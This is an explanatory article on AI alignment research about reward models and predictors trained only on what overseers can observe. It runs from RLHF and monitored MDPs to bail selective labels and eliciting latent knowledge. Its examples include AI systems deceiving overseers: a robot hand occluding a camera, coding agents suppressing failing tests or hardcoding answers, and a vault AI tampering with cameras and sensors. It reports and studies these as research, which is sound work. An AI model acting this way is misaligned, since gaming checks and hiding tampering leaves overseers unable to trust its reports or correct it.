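# How reward models and predictors generalise when trained only on what the overseer could observe

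## What does it mean to train an AI only on what its overseer can see?

Many AI systems learn from people's judgments of their behaviour, so what they learn depends on what those people can see. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. They showed people pairs of short video clips, asked which clip came closer to the goal, and trained the system towards whatever people preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the object as a ball. In its account, evaluators sometimes approved the wrong behaviour because they believed the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it.

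The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the evaluators could judge only what they saw, and from a single camera angle, grasping a ball and hovering in front of it look alike. The researchers fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The more general problem is that an overseer (the person or automated grader whose judgments train an AI) sees some part of what the AI does, and the AI then has to act in situations where the overseer sees less, or nothing, or the wrong thing.

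### How human judgments become a training signal

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic terms using a thermostat. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature. An action is something the system can do, such as turning on the heater. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number given at each step, here +1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training changes the policy to increase its expected return.

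Most of what people want from an AI can't be written as a one-line reward, the way a thermostat's goal can. OpenAI's team spent two hours writing a reward formula for a simulated robot's backflip. They found the resulting flip much less elegant than the one they trained from about 900 human judgments, which took an evaluator less than an hour to give.

That second route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that later work builds on. It is a loop:

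1. The policy acts, and the computer records what happens.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible.
3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the behaviour that people preferred.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to score well on the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

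The reward model is there because human attention is expensive. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model filled in the rest. (Christiano and colleagues call it a "reward predictor". A predictor in the plain sense is something else: a model that learns to forecast what sensors or other measurements will show after given actions, whether or not anyone would like the outcome.)

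With a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward model usually gives the answer a single score. Lambert notes that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. Another part uses a program to check answers, for example by running tests on code, and rewards those that pass. The checking program is an overseer too, and a test suite covers only what its writers thought to test.

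Fitting a reward model requires some hypothesis about how people's choices reflect what they value. The standard one, in the form that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · [G(A) − G(B)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A and B are two courses of events, and G is the return of each. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The positive number β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. With β = 1, the evaluator picks each of two equally good options half the time, but picks the better one 73% of the time if its return is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Developers look for the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable.

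The formula uses only the difference in return, so adding ten points to every return changes no prediction. The sigmoid gives each difference a distinct probability, so anyone who knew all the choice probabilities could work out every difference. From those they could recover the whole return function, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Skalse and others. With unlimited comparisons from such an evaluator, the feedback would therefore be enough to identify the best policy.

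The guarantee assumes that the evaluator responds to G(A), the return of what actually happened, but a real evaluator has only a video, a transcript or a report. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that standard approaches treat people's preferences as depending only on what actually took place. The formula can represent an erratic evaluator with a low β, and Christiano and colleagues also allow for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. These mistakes have no consistent direction, so they average out in a larger sample. But an evaluator who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasping one makes the same mistake every time, and a larger sample only reinforces it. Such an evaluator rewards the apparent return, meaning the return they believe occurred, which can differ from the true one.

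### Two rules that fit the same feedback

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant, and the overseer judges its work by reading a test report, which lists the automated checks that passed or failed. One test fails because the program has a bug. The assistant can fix the bug, leave it alone, delete the failing test in plain view, or suppress the test in a configuration file where nobody looks. A reward model might learn the rule "reward fixed bugs" or the rule "reward reports the overseer approves of".

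| Action | What the overseer sees | Overseer's score | "Reward fixed bugs" | "Reward approved reports" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | Clean report | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leave the bug | Failing test | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Openly delete the test | Deleted test | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Suppress the test out of sight | Clean report | None, or +1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the training data cover only fixing, leaving and open deletion. The overseer understands all of these and scores them correctly, so both rules reproduce the scores exactly. Adding ten thousand more bugs would not separate the rules if the overseer judged each one correctly, because "good" and "approved" would still coincide. The rules give different scores only where the overseer would be fooled, so a training set without such cases fits both equally well.

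The −1 for open deletion could teach the reward model that tampering with tests is bad, or only that tampering is bad when the overseer notices it. Nothing in the data favours the more general lesson.

When developers leave suppression out of training, it is a missing label, meaning a case that received no feedback because the overseer did not see it or could not judge it. The data do not determine which of the rules the assistant learns, so that depends on something else, such as the learner's built-in bias towards certain kinds of rule. The assistant may well turn out honest, but the feedback would not be the cause.

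Now suppose the developers include suppression in the data. The overseer reads a clean report and gives it +1. This is a misleading label, meaning wrong feedback on a case that looked better (or, in other examples, worse) than it was. The data now favour the approved-report rule, which has an error of zero on this case. The fixed-bug rule gives −1 where the label is +1, a squared error of 4. A learner that fits its data well, as its designers asked, will move towards the wrong rule.

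Training on comparisons gives the same result as training on scores. With β set to 1, suppose the overseer chooses between a suppressed test and a bug left alone. The overseer picks the suppressed test, which gives a clean report. That choice has a probability of 88% under the approved-report rule but 50% under the fixed-bug rule, since the bug remains either way. The overseer rates a suppressed test and a real fix as equal, as the approved-report rule implies, whereas under the fixed-bug rule the real fix should win 88% of the time.

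The original RLHF procedure produced both missing and misleading labels. When a person said that two clips could not be compared, Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the data, so its label was missing. Labels were misleading when a robot hand moved between the camera and an object, and evaluators thought it was grasping the object. Adding white lines to the scene as depth cues fixed this because there were labels to correct, but a clearer view doesn't help with cases the overseer never sees.

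Labels missing at random are not a worry, because even if only 1% of cases are labelled, they still resemble the rest. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses this kind of training, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of occasions but its performance counts on all of them. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes up a harder version, where developers can evaluate the reward in some settings but the policy must also succeed in others where they cannot. Suppressing a test is a bad case of the harder version, because the lack of oversight both removes the label and makes the two rules give different answers.

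A missing label can also become a misleading one. Suppose the reward model has learned the approved-report rule. It then scores suppression as highly as a real fix, and because suppression is usually less work, reinforcement learning may well find it. In the RLHF loop, people then compare examples of the new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting feedback during training in this way keeps the system from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. It should do so where people can recognise the trick, but here they see a clean report and approve it, so suppression, previously unlabelled, enters the training data marked as good.

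Predictors have a similar problem. A predictor that forecasts test reports will correctly forecast a clean report whether the bug was fixed or only suppressed. If developers then train an extra component to answer "is the bug fixed?", using only cases that people can check, it may learn to output either what the predictor has inferred (a direct translator) or what a person reading the report would believe (a human simulator).

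The suppressed test is also a realistic example. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily write the expected test answers directly into the program or edit the test files. The researchers observed explicit cheating by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Seeing everything and still not being able to judge

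An overseer with complete access can end up in the same position as one who lacks information. Lang and Forré distinguish an evaluator who does not receive the whole course of events from one who receives all of it but cannot work out the features that matter. Their example of the second is an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which the evaluator can read in full but may lack the competence to check. Such an evaluator can decline to answer, which leaves a missing label, or judge by how convincing the proof looks, which risks a misleading one.

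Lack of time has the same effect. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without help from an AI, four of the five participants averaged 49% correct. The fifth averaged 89% under the same limit, so overseers vary a good deal in how much they can judge.

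Overseers are already very short of time to review software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of AI work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts could not understand. If nobody has time to read the code, overseers can only judge it by the test report.

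*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents that pass the tests they can see also meet the full specification. It gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might need both in a single query. Every model could reach a near-perfect score on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap tended to grow with the size of the program. It was at most 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and as much as 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised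 the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole shortfall reward hacking, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger shortfalls, and a program whose parts do not work together may just be poorly engineered. The agents also worked against the tests during a task, and the study did not retrain them on the results. But an overseer who reads only the report cannot tell bad engineering from cheating, and a label based on that report would be misleading in either case.

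Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people cannot fully see or judge without help. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrates the need for it with an office-cleaning robot. The owner cares how happy they would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so training has to use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug passes that check. The owner in this example lacks time, whereas Bowman and colleagues define the problem in terms of skill, focusing on systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of what the task requires. Research on scalable oversight methods has made progress in limited settings, but as of October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier AI lab using one in production.

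## What does a reward model assume about cases where no reward was ever shown?

Missing labels are easiest to study when any feedback given is truthful. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a household robot whose owner praises it for clean dishes and scolds it for spilling water. When the owner goes out, the feedback stops, but a puddle on the kitchen floor is just as unwelcome. They use this example to argue that reinforcement learning needs a way to represent rewards that exist but that the agent does not see. In the standard framework, the Markov decision process, the agent receives a number after every action, so missing feedback must also be given a number. If that number is zero, the robot learns that spilling water carries no penalty while the house is empty.

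### A monitor that hides rewards without changing them

The monitored Markov decision process has two parts. The environment has states, actions and rewards as usual. The monitor has states and actions of its own (the owner is in or out, the robot asks for feedback or doesn't), and these determine whether the agent sees the environment's reward. At step t the environment produces a reward r_E(t), and the agent observes either that number or the symbol ⊥, which means "no reward observed" and is different from zero. The monitor can also carry a reward r_M(t), such as a small cost for asking. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

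Σ γ^(t−1) · [ r_E(t) + r_M(t) ],

where γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains the environment's true reward at every step, so unseen rewards count in full.

A monitor is truthful if it only ever shows the true reward or nothing (⊥), so its labels can be missing but never misleading. Parisi and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving from B to A has a reward of −10, and moving back has a reward of 2. Moving from B to C has a reward of −1, and moving back has a reward of 1. The agent can ask to see the reward for any move without penalty. Its best option is to move back and forth between B and C, for a total of zero. But if it treats ⊥ as zero, it can skip the request on the way to A, ask on the way back, and record a total of 2 for each round trip when the true total is −8.

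That mistake comes from how the agent interprets moves where it was shown no reward, and asking for feedback on every move would correct it. Now suppose the monitor clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Both round trips then appear to lose 1 and gain 1. Asking for more feedback doesn't help, because the monitor no longer reports the true rewards.

### Why more data cannot settle some cases

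Even a truthful monitor may never show some rewards. Parisi and colleagues call two monitored processes indistinguishable if every policy produces the same observations with the same probabilities in both. Such processes can differ only in rewards that the agent never sees. A process is solvable if at least one policy is optimal in every process indistinguishable from it. Otherwise it is unsolvable. The extreme case is a hopeless process, in which the observations give no information about the environment's rewards, for instance because the monitor never shows any.

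Take a grid where one cell on the way to a visible goal always returns ⊥. In one possible world that cell pays +1, and the best policy walks across it. In another it pays −1, and the best policy goes round. The agent sees ⊥ there in both worlds. A learning algorithm has only its observations to work from, so if it settles on the best policy for one world it will settle on the same policy in the other, where that policy is wrong. A million more visits to the cell produce a million more ⊥ symbols. (The case is unsolvable but not hopeless, since the agent can still learn to reach the goal.)

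Parisi and colleagues proved that an agent can learn an optimal policy in a finite process if it can keep returning to every state, every environment reward is shown at least some of the time, and the monitor is truthful. Their algorithm keeps a table of the average reward seen so far for each state and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor shows nothing. This table is the simplest kind of reward model. It doesn't generalise, so an entry that never receives a reward keeps its initial value.

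### Watering plants in a half-watched room

Tables do not scale to large environments, and replacing them with neural networks changes the problem because networks generalise. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters plants in a 10-by-10 grid room. Eight plants stand at random positions, all fully dry at the start. At each step the robot moves one cell, waters, or stays put. The reward is +1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for watering the bare floor. An episode lasts 100 steps, each with a 5% chance that a random plant dries out a little. A table for this room would need more than 10^21 entries.

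In the opening experiment the robot could ask to see its reward at a cost of 0.2 per step. The best policy asks during training, until it knows how to water, and then stops asking. Mohammedalamen and Bowling compared three ways of handling the steps with no observed reward:

- With unseen rewards set to zero, the robot went on asking for monitoring at every step.
- With those steps thrown away, it learned to ask whenever it watered, because it had only ever learned from watering under observation.
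- With a neural network trained on the observed rewards and used to predict the rest, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return.

In this experiment, the robot could get a label for anything it asked about. In the next, the monitor covered only the left half of the room, so the robot could never get labels for the right. Each side had the same number of plants. This process is unsolvable by the definition above, because nothing the robot can observe rules out a world where plants on the right should stay dry. The researchers trained the reward model only on the left half, but the robot still watered plants properly on both sides and earned about as much reward on the right as on the left.

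The design of the reward model helped. It took as input what the robot saw and did, but not whether the monitor was on, so it could not easily express a rule such as "watering is rewarded only when the monitor is on". However, the robot's view included the walls, which look different on the two sides. The policy network received the monitor's state, but it learned from the reward model's predicted rewards.

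In the journal version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) report that the alternatives to the reward model did worse in the same room. With unseen rewards set to zero, the robot neglected every plant on the right and often spilled water on the floor. With unseen steps discarded, it watered some of the plants on the right but avoided those near the walls. The reward model's success also depended on when training stopped, because returns began to fall on both sides of the room somewhere between five and seven million steps. The researchers tentatively attribute this decline to the networks losing their ability to adapt.

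### The same habit applied to cacti

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added four cacti to the unmonitored half, which already had four ordinary plants. Watering a cactus carries a penalty of 1, which the robot never observes. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants.

The robot could tell a plant from a cactus. Three numbers encode each cell's contents: [1, 1, 0] for a plant, [0, 1, 1] for a cactus and [0, 0, 0] for bare floor. But the monitored half contains only plants and floor, which can be separated perfectly by checking for a 1 in either the first or the middle position. These two rules disagree on a cactus, whose code has a 0 in the first position and a 1 in the middle. The rewards in the monitored half can't show which rule is right, just as correctly judged bug fixes could not separate "reward fixed bugs" from "reward approved reports".

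The 2026 version gives this failure a measure. Overgeneralisation is the reward model's mean squared error on unmonitored cases divided by its mean squared error on monitored ones:

overgeneralisation = E[ (predicted − true reward)² | not shown ] / E[ (predicted − true reward)² | shown ].

A ratio near 1 means that the model predicts unseen rewards as well as seen ones. In the half-watched room without cacti, the ratio was 1.004 ± 0.013. With cacti, it was about 2 billion ± 68 trillion. The second figure is a poor measurement because its denominator, the error on monitored cases, had shrunk almost to zero, which made the ratio enormous and unstable. The error curves are more informative. The error on cacti stayed high throughout training, while the error on everything the monitor covered went to zero. Further training on the same labels increased the ratio because it reduced only the error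 on monitored cases.

### Training a policy on the worst of 500 reward models

If several rules fit the labels, different networks trained on those labels may learn different rules, and their disagreement could serve as a warning. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) used this idea in a method for ordinary reinforcement learning. The procedure repeatedly draws N reward functions from a collection, finds the k that score the current policy worst, and improves the policy's performance under those k. When k equals N, the policy maximises the average predicted reward, whereas a much smaller k makes it maximise reward under the most pessimistic predictions. Actions then lose value if the networks disagree about their reward and keep it if the networks agree, so the policy shifts towards familiar actions.

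Mohammedalamen and Bowling adapted the method to the watering robot. They trained 500 reward models from different random starting points and moved the robot to a "botanical garden". The monitored half now held four plants and four cacti, so the robot could learn about both. The unmonitored half held four of each, plus four novel plants with codes that never appeared on the monitored side. The table gives average waterings per episode over 30 runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

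| Plant | Single reward model | Average of ten | Worst five of ten | Worst one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored half | 3.28 (3.00 to 3.56) | 4.78 (4.44 to 5.09) | 4.27 (3.85 to 4.68) | 4.22 (3.83 to 4.55) |
| Ordinary, unmonitored half | 4.13 (3.80 to 4.43) | 5.45 (5.08 to 5.78) | 4.83 (4.31 to 5.24) | 4.77 (4.41 to 5.14) |
| Novel [1, 0, 0] | 4.01 (0.81 to 8.02) | 1.23 (1.10 to 1.37) | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.90) | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.80) |
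| Novel [1, 1, 1] | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) | 0.05 (0.05 to 0.06) | 0.04 (0.03 to 0.05) |
| Novel [0, 1, 0] | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.01) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No policy watered the two remaining novel types, [0, 0, 1] and [1, 0, 1]. The type [1, 0, 0] is the inverse of a cactus, and Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated it as a "super-plant". It has the 1 that plants have and cacti lack, but not the 1 that cacti have and plants lack.

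They describe the cautious policies as watering novel plants up to five times less than the single reward model does. That comparison depends on the figure of 4.01 for [1, 0, 0], which is very uncertain. At the bottom of its interval, 0.81, the single model waters barely more often than the most cautious policy. Most of the drop also came from replacing one model with the plain average of ten, which adds no caution and lowered the figure from 4.01 to 1.23. Preparing for the worst then lowered it only to 0.75.

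The average of ten is also the fair baseline for judging the drawbacks of caution. Compared with it, the most cautious policy watered the [1, 0, 0] type 39% less, but it also watered ordinary plants about 12% less in both halves of the room. Another drawback is computing time, since the 500 reward models took about 83 hours of GPU time to train, at ten minutes each.

We cannot tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, because the researchers do not specify whether the novel plants would have benefited from water. The experiment shows that the policy avoided unfamiliar things, which is right if they are like cacti and wasteful if they are like plants that need water. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also report no ensemble result for the most informative case, the room where the cacti were unexpected. This kind of caution works only where the networks disagree. If all 500 had learned to water anything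 with a 1 in the middle, the worst prediction for a cactus would have been as high as the best.

### Assuming the worst, or the best

A policy can also be pessimistic without using any networks. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) assign the lowest possible reward to anything whose reward is never shown, then look for the policy that does best in that worst case, which they call minimax-optimal. In their illustration, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it will never see, which is either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The minimax-optimal policy takes the gold even if the unseen object is the chest.

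The difficulty is to know when to give up, because a reward that has not appeared yet may still appear. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In some it goes looking for rewards it has never observed, and in the others it treats whatever is still missing as the minimum. Kazemipour and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the policy falls more than ε short of the minimax-optimal value on at most roughly

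|S| · |A| · H / ( ε³ · (1−γ)⁵ · ρ )

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest episode, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance that the monitor shows a reward. A monitor that works one time in twenty thus makes the bound twenty times larger than one that always works. Rewards that never appear do not enter ρ, since the algorithm stops waiting for them.

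In a test grid where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, the algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells that never showed a reward. An earlier algorithm kept visiting those cells because its random initial guesses about them never changed. Assuming the worst about the hidden cells was correct in this test because the researchers had set their true reward to −10, the lowest possible. The same rule would do badly in the half-watched room. Nothing on the right side ever shows a reward, not even standing still, so a minimax-optimal robot would leave that side at once and let its plants die.

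Optimism, the usual way to encourage exploration, fails differently. In *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024), an agent in a corridor has a small coin close by on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It sees a coin's reward only if it first presses a button, which reduces its total reward. An optimistic agent starts out expecting a high reward from both coins. Normally, collecting the small coin would correct that expectation, but the agent can't see the coin's reward without pressing the button. So it keeps taking the small coin, which is nearer, and never presses the button.

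### Judges, bail and the overlap condition

Statisticians know the same difficulty as the selective labels problem. The standard example is bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict whether the defendant would come back to court. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes it as

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1, and Y is not observed if D = 0,

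where D = 1 means that the judge granted bail and Y = 1 that the defendant returned. The judge plays the part of the monitor. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) puts it, past bail decisions censor the very outcomes that the tools are designed to predict. Similar gaps arise with medical tests, hiring and credit, according to the survey of applications in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024): a bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

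A model trained only on released defendants estimates how likely a person is to return given that a judge already thought them safe to release, but its users want to know how likely any defendant with the same record is to return. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this point in general terms. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and the judge also notices whose family came to the hearing, which is not in the record. The judge releases 60, of whom 54 return, and detains 40, of whom 20 would have returned. The model learns a return rate of 90% for this record, when the true rate is 74%. More cases from the same judge would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 74%.

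Two conditions together justify carrying labels over from released defendants to detained ones. Write X for everything the model knows about a case. The overlap condition is

P(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x on which people will use the model,

so that every kind of case had some chance of getting a label. The other condition is that, among cases with the same x, the decision to release carries no further information about the outcome:

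P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 0).

The 100 defendants satisfy overlap but violate the other condition. If every judge detained everyone with an outstanding warrant, overlap would fail too, and the data would contain nothing about how such people behave when released. In practice, the probability of release should also be well above zero, or a few unusual cases will determine the estimate.

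*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) fills some of these gaps by using differences between judges. Courts often assign judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so a lenient judge supplies labels for the kind of defendant a strict one would detain. This provides no labels for defendants whom every judge detains. For them, the 2018 paper proposes using the experts' prediction as the label when they consistently predict the same outcome. But this replaces the missing label with the overseer's opinion, which is misleading whenever the experts are all wrong. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in such labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

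These conditions closely match those of the monitored process. Parisi and colleagues' requirement that every reward is sometimes observed is a form of overlap. Their monitor can hide a reward but cannot change it, which satisfies the other condition. Overlap is missing when developers train a language model only on problems easy enough for people to check, or only in episodes that somebody monitors.

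Whether a set of cases has overlap depends on how one describes them. The half-watched room has no overlap if cases are described by location, because no cell on the right ever produced a label. If they are described by content, it has overlap for everything that affects the reward, because dry plants, wet plants and bare floor all appear on the left with their rewards. The reward model was correct on the right half because it generalised by content and the true reward depended only on content. The cactus room lacks overlap under either description, because no cactus ever stood where the monitor could see it.

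The reward model could not distinguish the two rooms from its labels, because the monitored half of each contained four ordinary plants and some floor, with the same rewards. In both rooms, the model extended the reward for watering to whatever it treated as a plant. This was right for the unmonitored plants in one room and wrong for the cacti in the other only because of the rewards Mohammedalamen and Bowling had chosen for the unmonitored halves. If they had made the unmonitored plants plastic and the cacti thirsty, the model's training would have been the same, but its predictions would have been wrong for the plants and right for the cacti.

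## Why can honest answers and answers that only look right fit the same training data?

The watering robot could not learn to leave cacti dry because it never received a reward signal for watering one. An AI that has the relevant information can still learn to leave it out of its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem using the example of a system that forecasts what a camera will show. The paper was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. To forecast correctly, the system may have to work out that someone will tamper with the camera. The problem is how to train it to tell people about the tampering.

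### A vault that can fool its owner

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and of devices for stopping thieves, which the owner doesn't know how to operate. The owner can only watch the room through a camera, so an AI runs the building in three steps:

1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow.
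2. People watch the forecasts and judge how good they look, and a second model learns to predict these judgments.
3. A search program goes through many sequences of actions, and the vault carries out the one whose forecast scores best.

People can follow the simplest plans, but most are too complicated, so they judge the footage instead. The search therefore compares plans only by how their footage looks. Suppose that fighting off a certain thief would make the footage look right 90% of the time, while putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would do so 99% of the time. Both plans count as the same kind of success, so the search picks the more reliable one, the picture, without any intent to deceive.

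The predictor's forecast for that plan is accurate, because the footage will show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must represent the tampering in some way to get such forecasts right. In one of their examples, a thief puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond and leaves, and some time later the screen rips. A predictor that forecasts the rip must have kept track of the screen. They call such information latent knowledge, because it shapes the forecast but people can't see it there. They call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

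The owner could install more cameras, and the report recommends having many independent sensors. But it advises against relying on them, because a more capable system might find a way round any set of sensors, and the owner would always be competing with their own security system. It would be better to ask the predictor, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

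### Two reporters with the same training score

The reporter is the part that answers such questions, using the predictor's internal state. The obvious way to train it is on cases where people are confident of the truth, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when people can't tell what happened.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor works like a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probability depends directly on the variables that point to it. The variables might include the actions, the voltage on a wire and the pixels of the footage. The predictor fixes the actions and the footage so far, works out how likely each combination of the other variables is, and uses this to predict the later footage. In this setup, people also have a Bayes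 net, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country".

Write z for the predictor's state, a for the actions, v(z) for the footage and q for the question. Two possible reporters are

direct translator: D(q, z) = the answer to q according to T(z),

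human simulator: S(q, z) = the answer to q according to H(a, v(z)).

T converts the predictor's variables into the person's. In the example, it finds the diamond's position and checks whether that is inside the vault. H is what a person would infer from the actions and the footage. The human simulator uses only the parts of z that appear on camera.

The training labels come from people who watched the footage, so they are answers according to H. The human simulator matches every label, and the direct translator matches the labels that are correct, assuming the predictor is right too. If people make no mistakes on the training questions, both reporters have zero loss, like the two rules for the coding assistant, and their answers differ only on hidden tampering.

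Misleading labels break the tie here too. If people get k of the n training questions wrong, and each mismatch costs 1, the human simulator's average loss is still 0 but the direct translator's is k/n. Training can also favour one network over another for reasons besides its loss. Let R be a penalty on some other property of a reporter, such as its size, and λ the weight of that penalty. The direct translator then has the better total score only if

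k/n < λ · (R_simulator − R_translator).

With perfect labels, k is 0 and everything depends on R. If the simulator has the lower penalty, perfect labels don't help.

Missing labels and misleading labels need different remedies. For misleading labels, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is sure that another is clearly better, training AI critics to point out how the person might be wrong, and rechecking the few training cases that most affect the reporter's behaviour. They think an error rate as low as one in a billion answers might be achievable. That seems optimistic, because it requires people to notice when they are unsure, and the evaluators who approved the hovering robot hand believed it was holding the object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing earlier, expected errors in the data to defeat this kind of training once AI became powerful enough. Christiano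 and colleagues' report treats missing labels as the more fundamental difficulty, and mostly assumes that the existing labels are correct.

It uses a game to look for a solution. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely.

### Giving people more to go on

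One proposal is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the answer wrong, unlike the direct translator. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks all 100 would also match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that no person could think of, such as one that corrupts the computer's memory through a physical effect unknown to people.

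AI assistants could teach people about such effects, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that methods such as debate between AIs can make the assistants honest. It objects that the predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors, and that this may pick up facts with far less computation than any process that also explains them. Christiano and colleagues compare a future model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train, and they want a solution that adds only a little to the computation needed for the original system. Within that limit, the assisted people would still miss some things that the predictor represents.

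People could instead search directly for the changes to their picture of the world that would most improve their forecasts. But the best picture for forecasting might contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to answer the question. The report calls this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts someone uses to describe the world.

A less demanding approach is to hold out some sensors. The predictor learns to forecast only the main camera, but people also check a second camera or a microphone before they answer. A reporter that simulates someone watching only the main camera would then make mistakes in training. However, a reporter could still predict what all the sensors will show and give the answer a person would give after checking them all. The predictor may hold enough information for this if it has picked up signs of the extra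 sensors, or can infer where they are from the owner's past habits. An AI that searches the building for sensors might also tamper with every one it finds, which would make the extra readings as misleading as the main camera's.

The same thing happens with a later experiment, such as an X-ray of the pedestal. The instruments might be compromised too. If people let the AI design the experiment, it could also propose one that tampers with the room, and they then couldn't tell from a worrying result whether anyone had tampered before.

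All these measures improve the labels and may well catch tampering that would otherwise succeed. They don't remove the human simulator, because each only makes the simulated person better informed. One proposal was to train on a series of increasingly careful overseers, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) argues that the reporter might instead learn to imitate H(M), a later overseer in the series who is more careful than any in the training data but is still fooled by some tampering.

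### Penalising the human simulator

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, developers can try to favour the honest one through the penalty R. A natural choice is for R to penalise complexity, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor.

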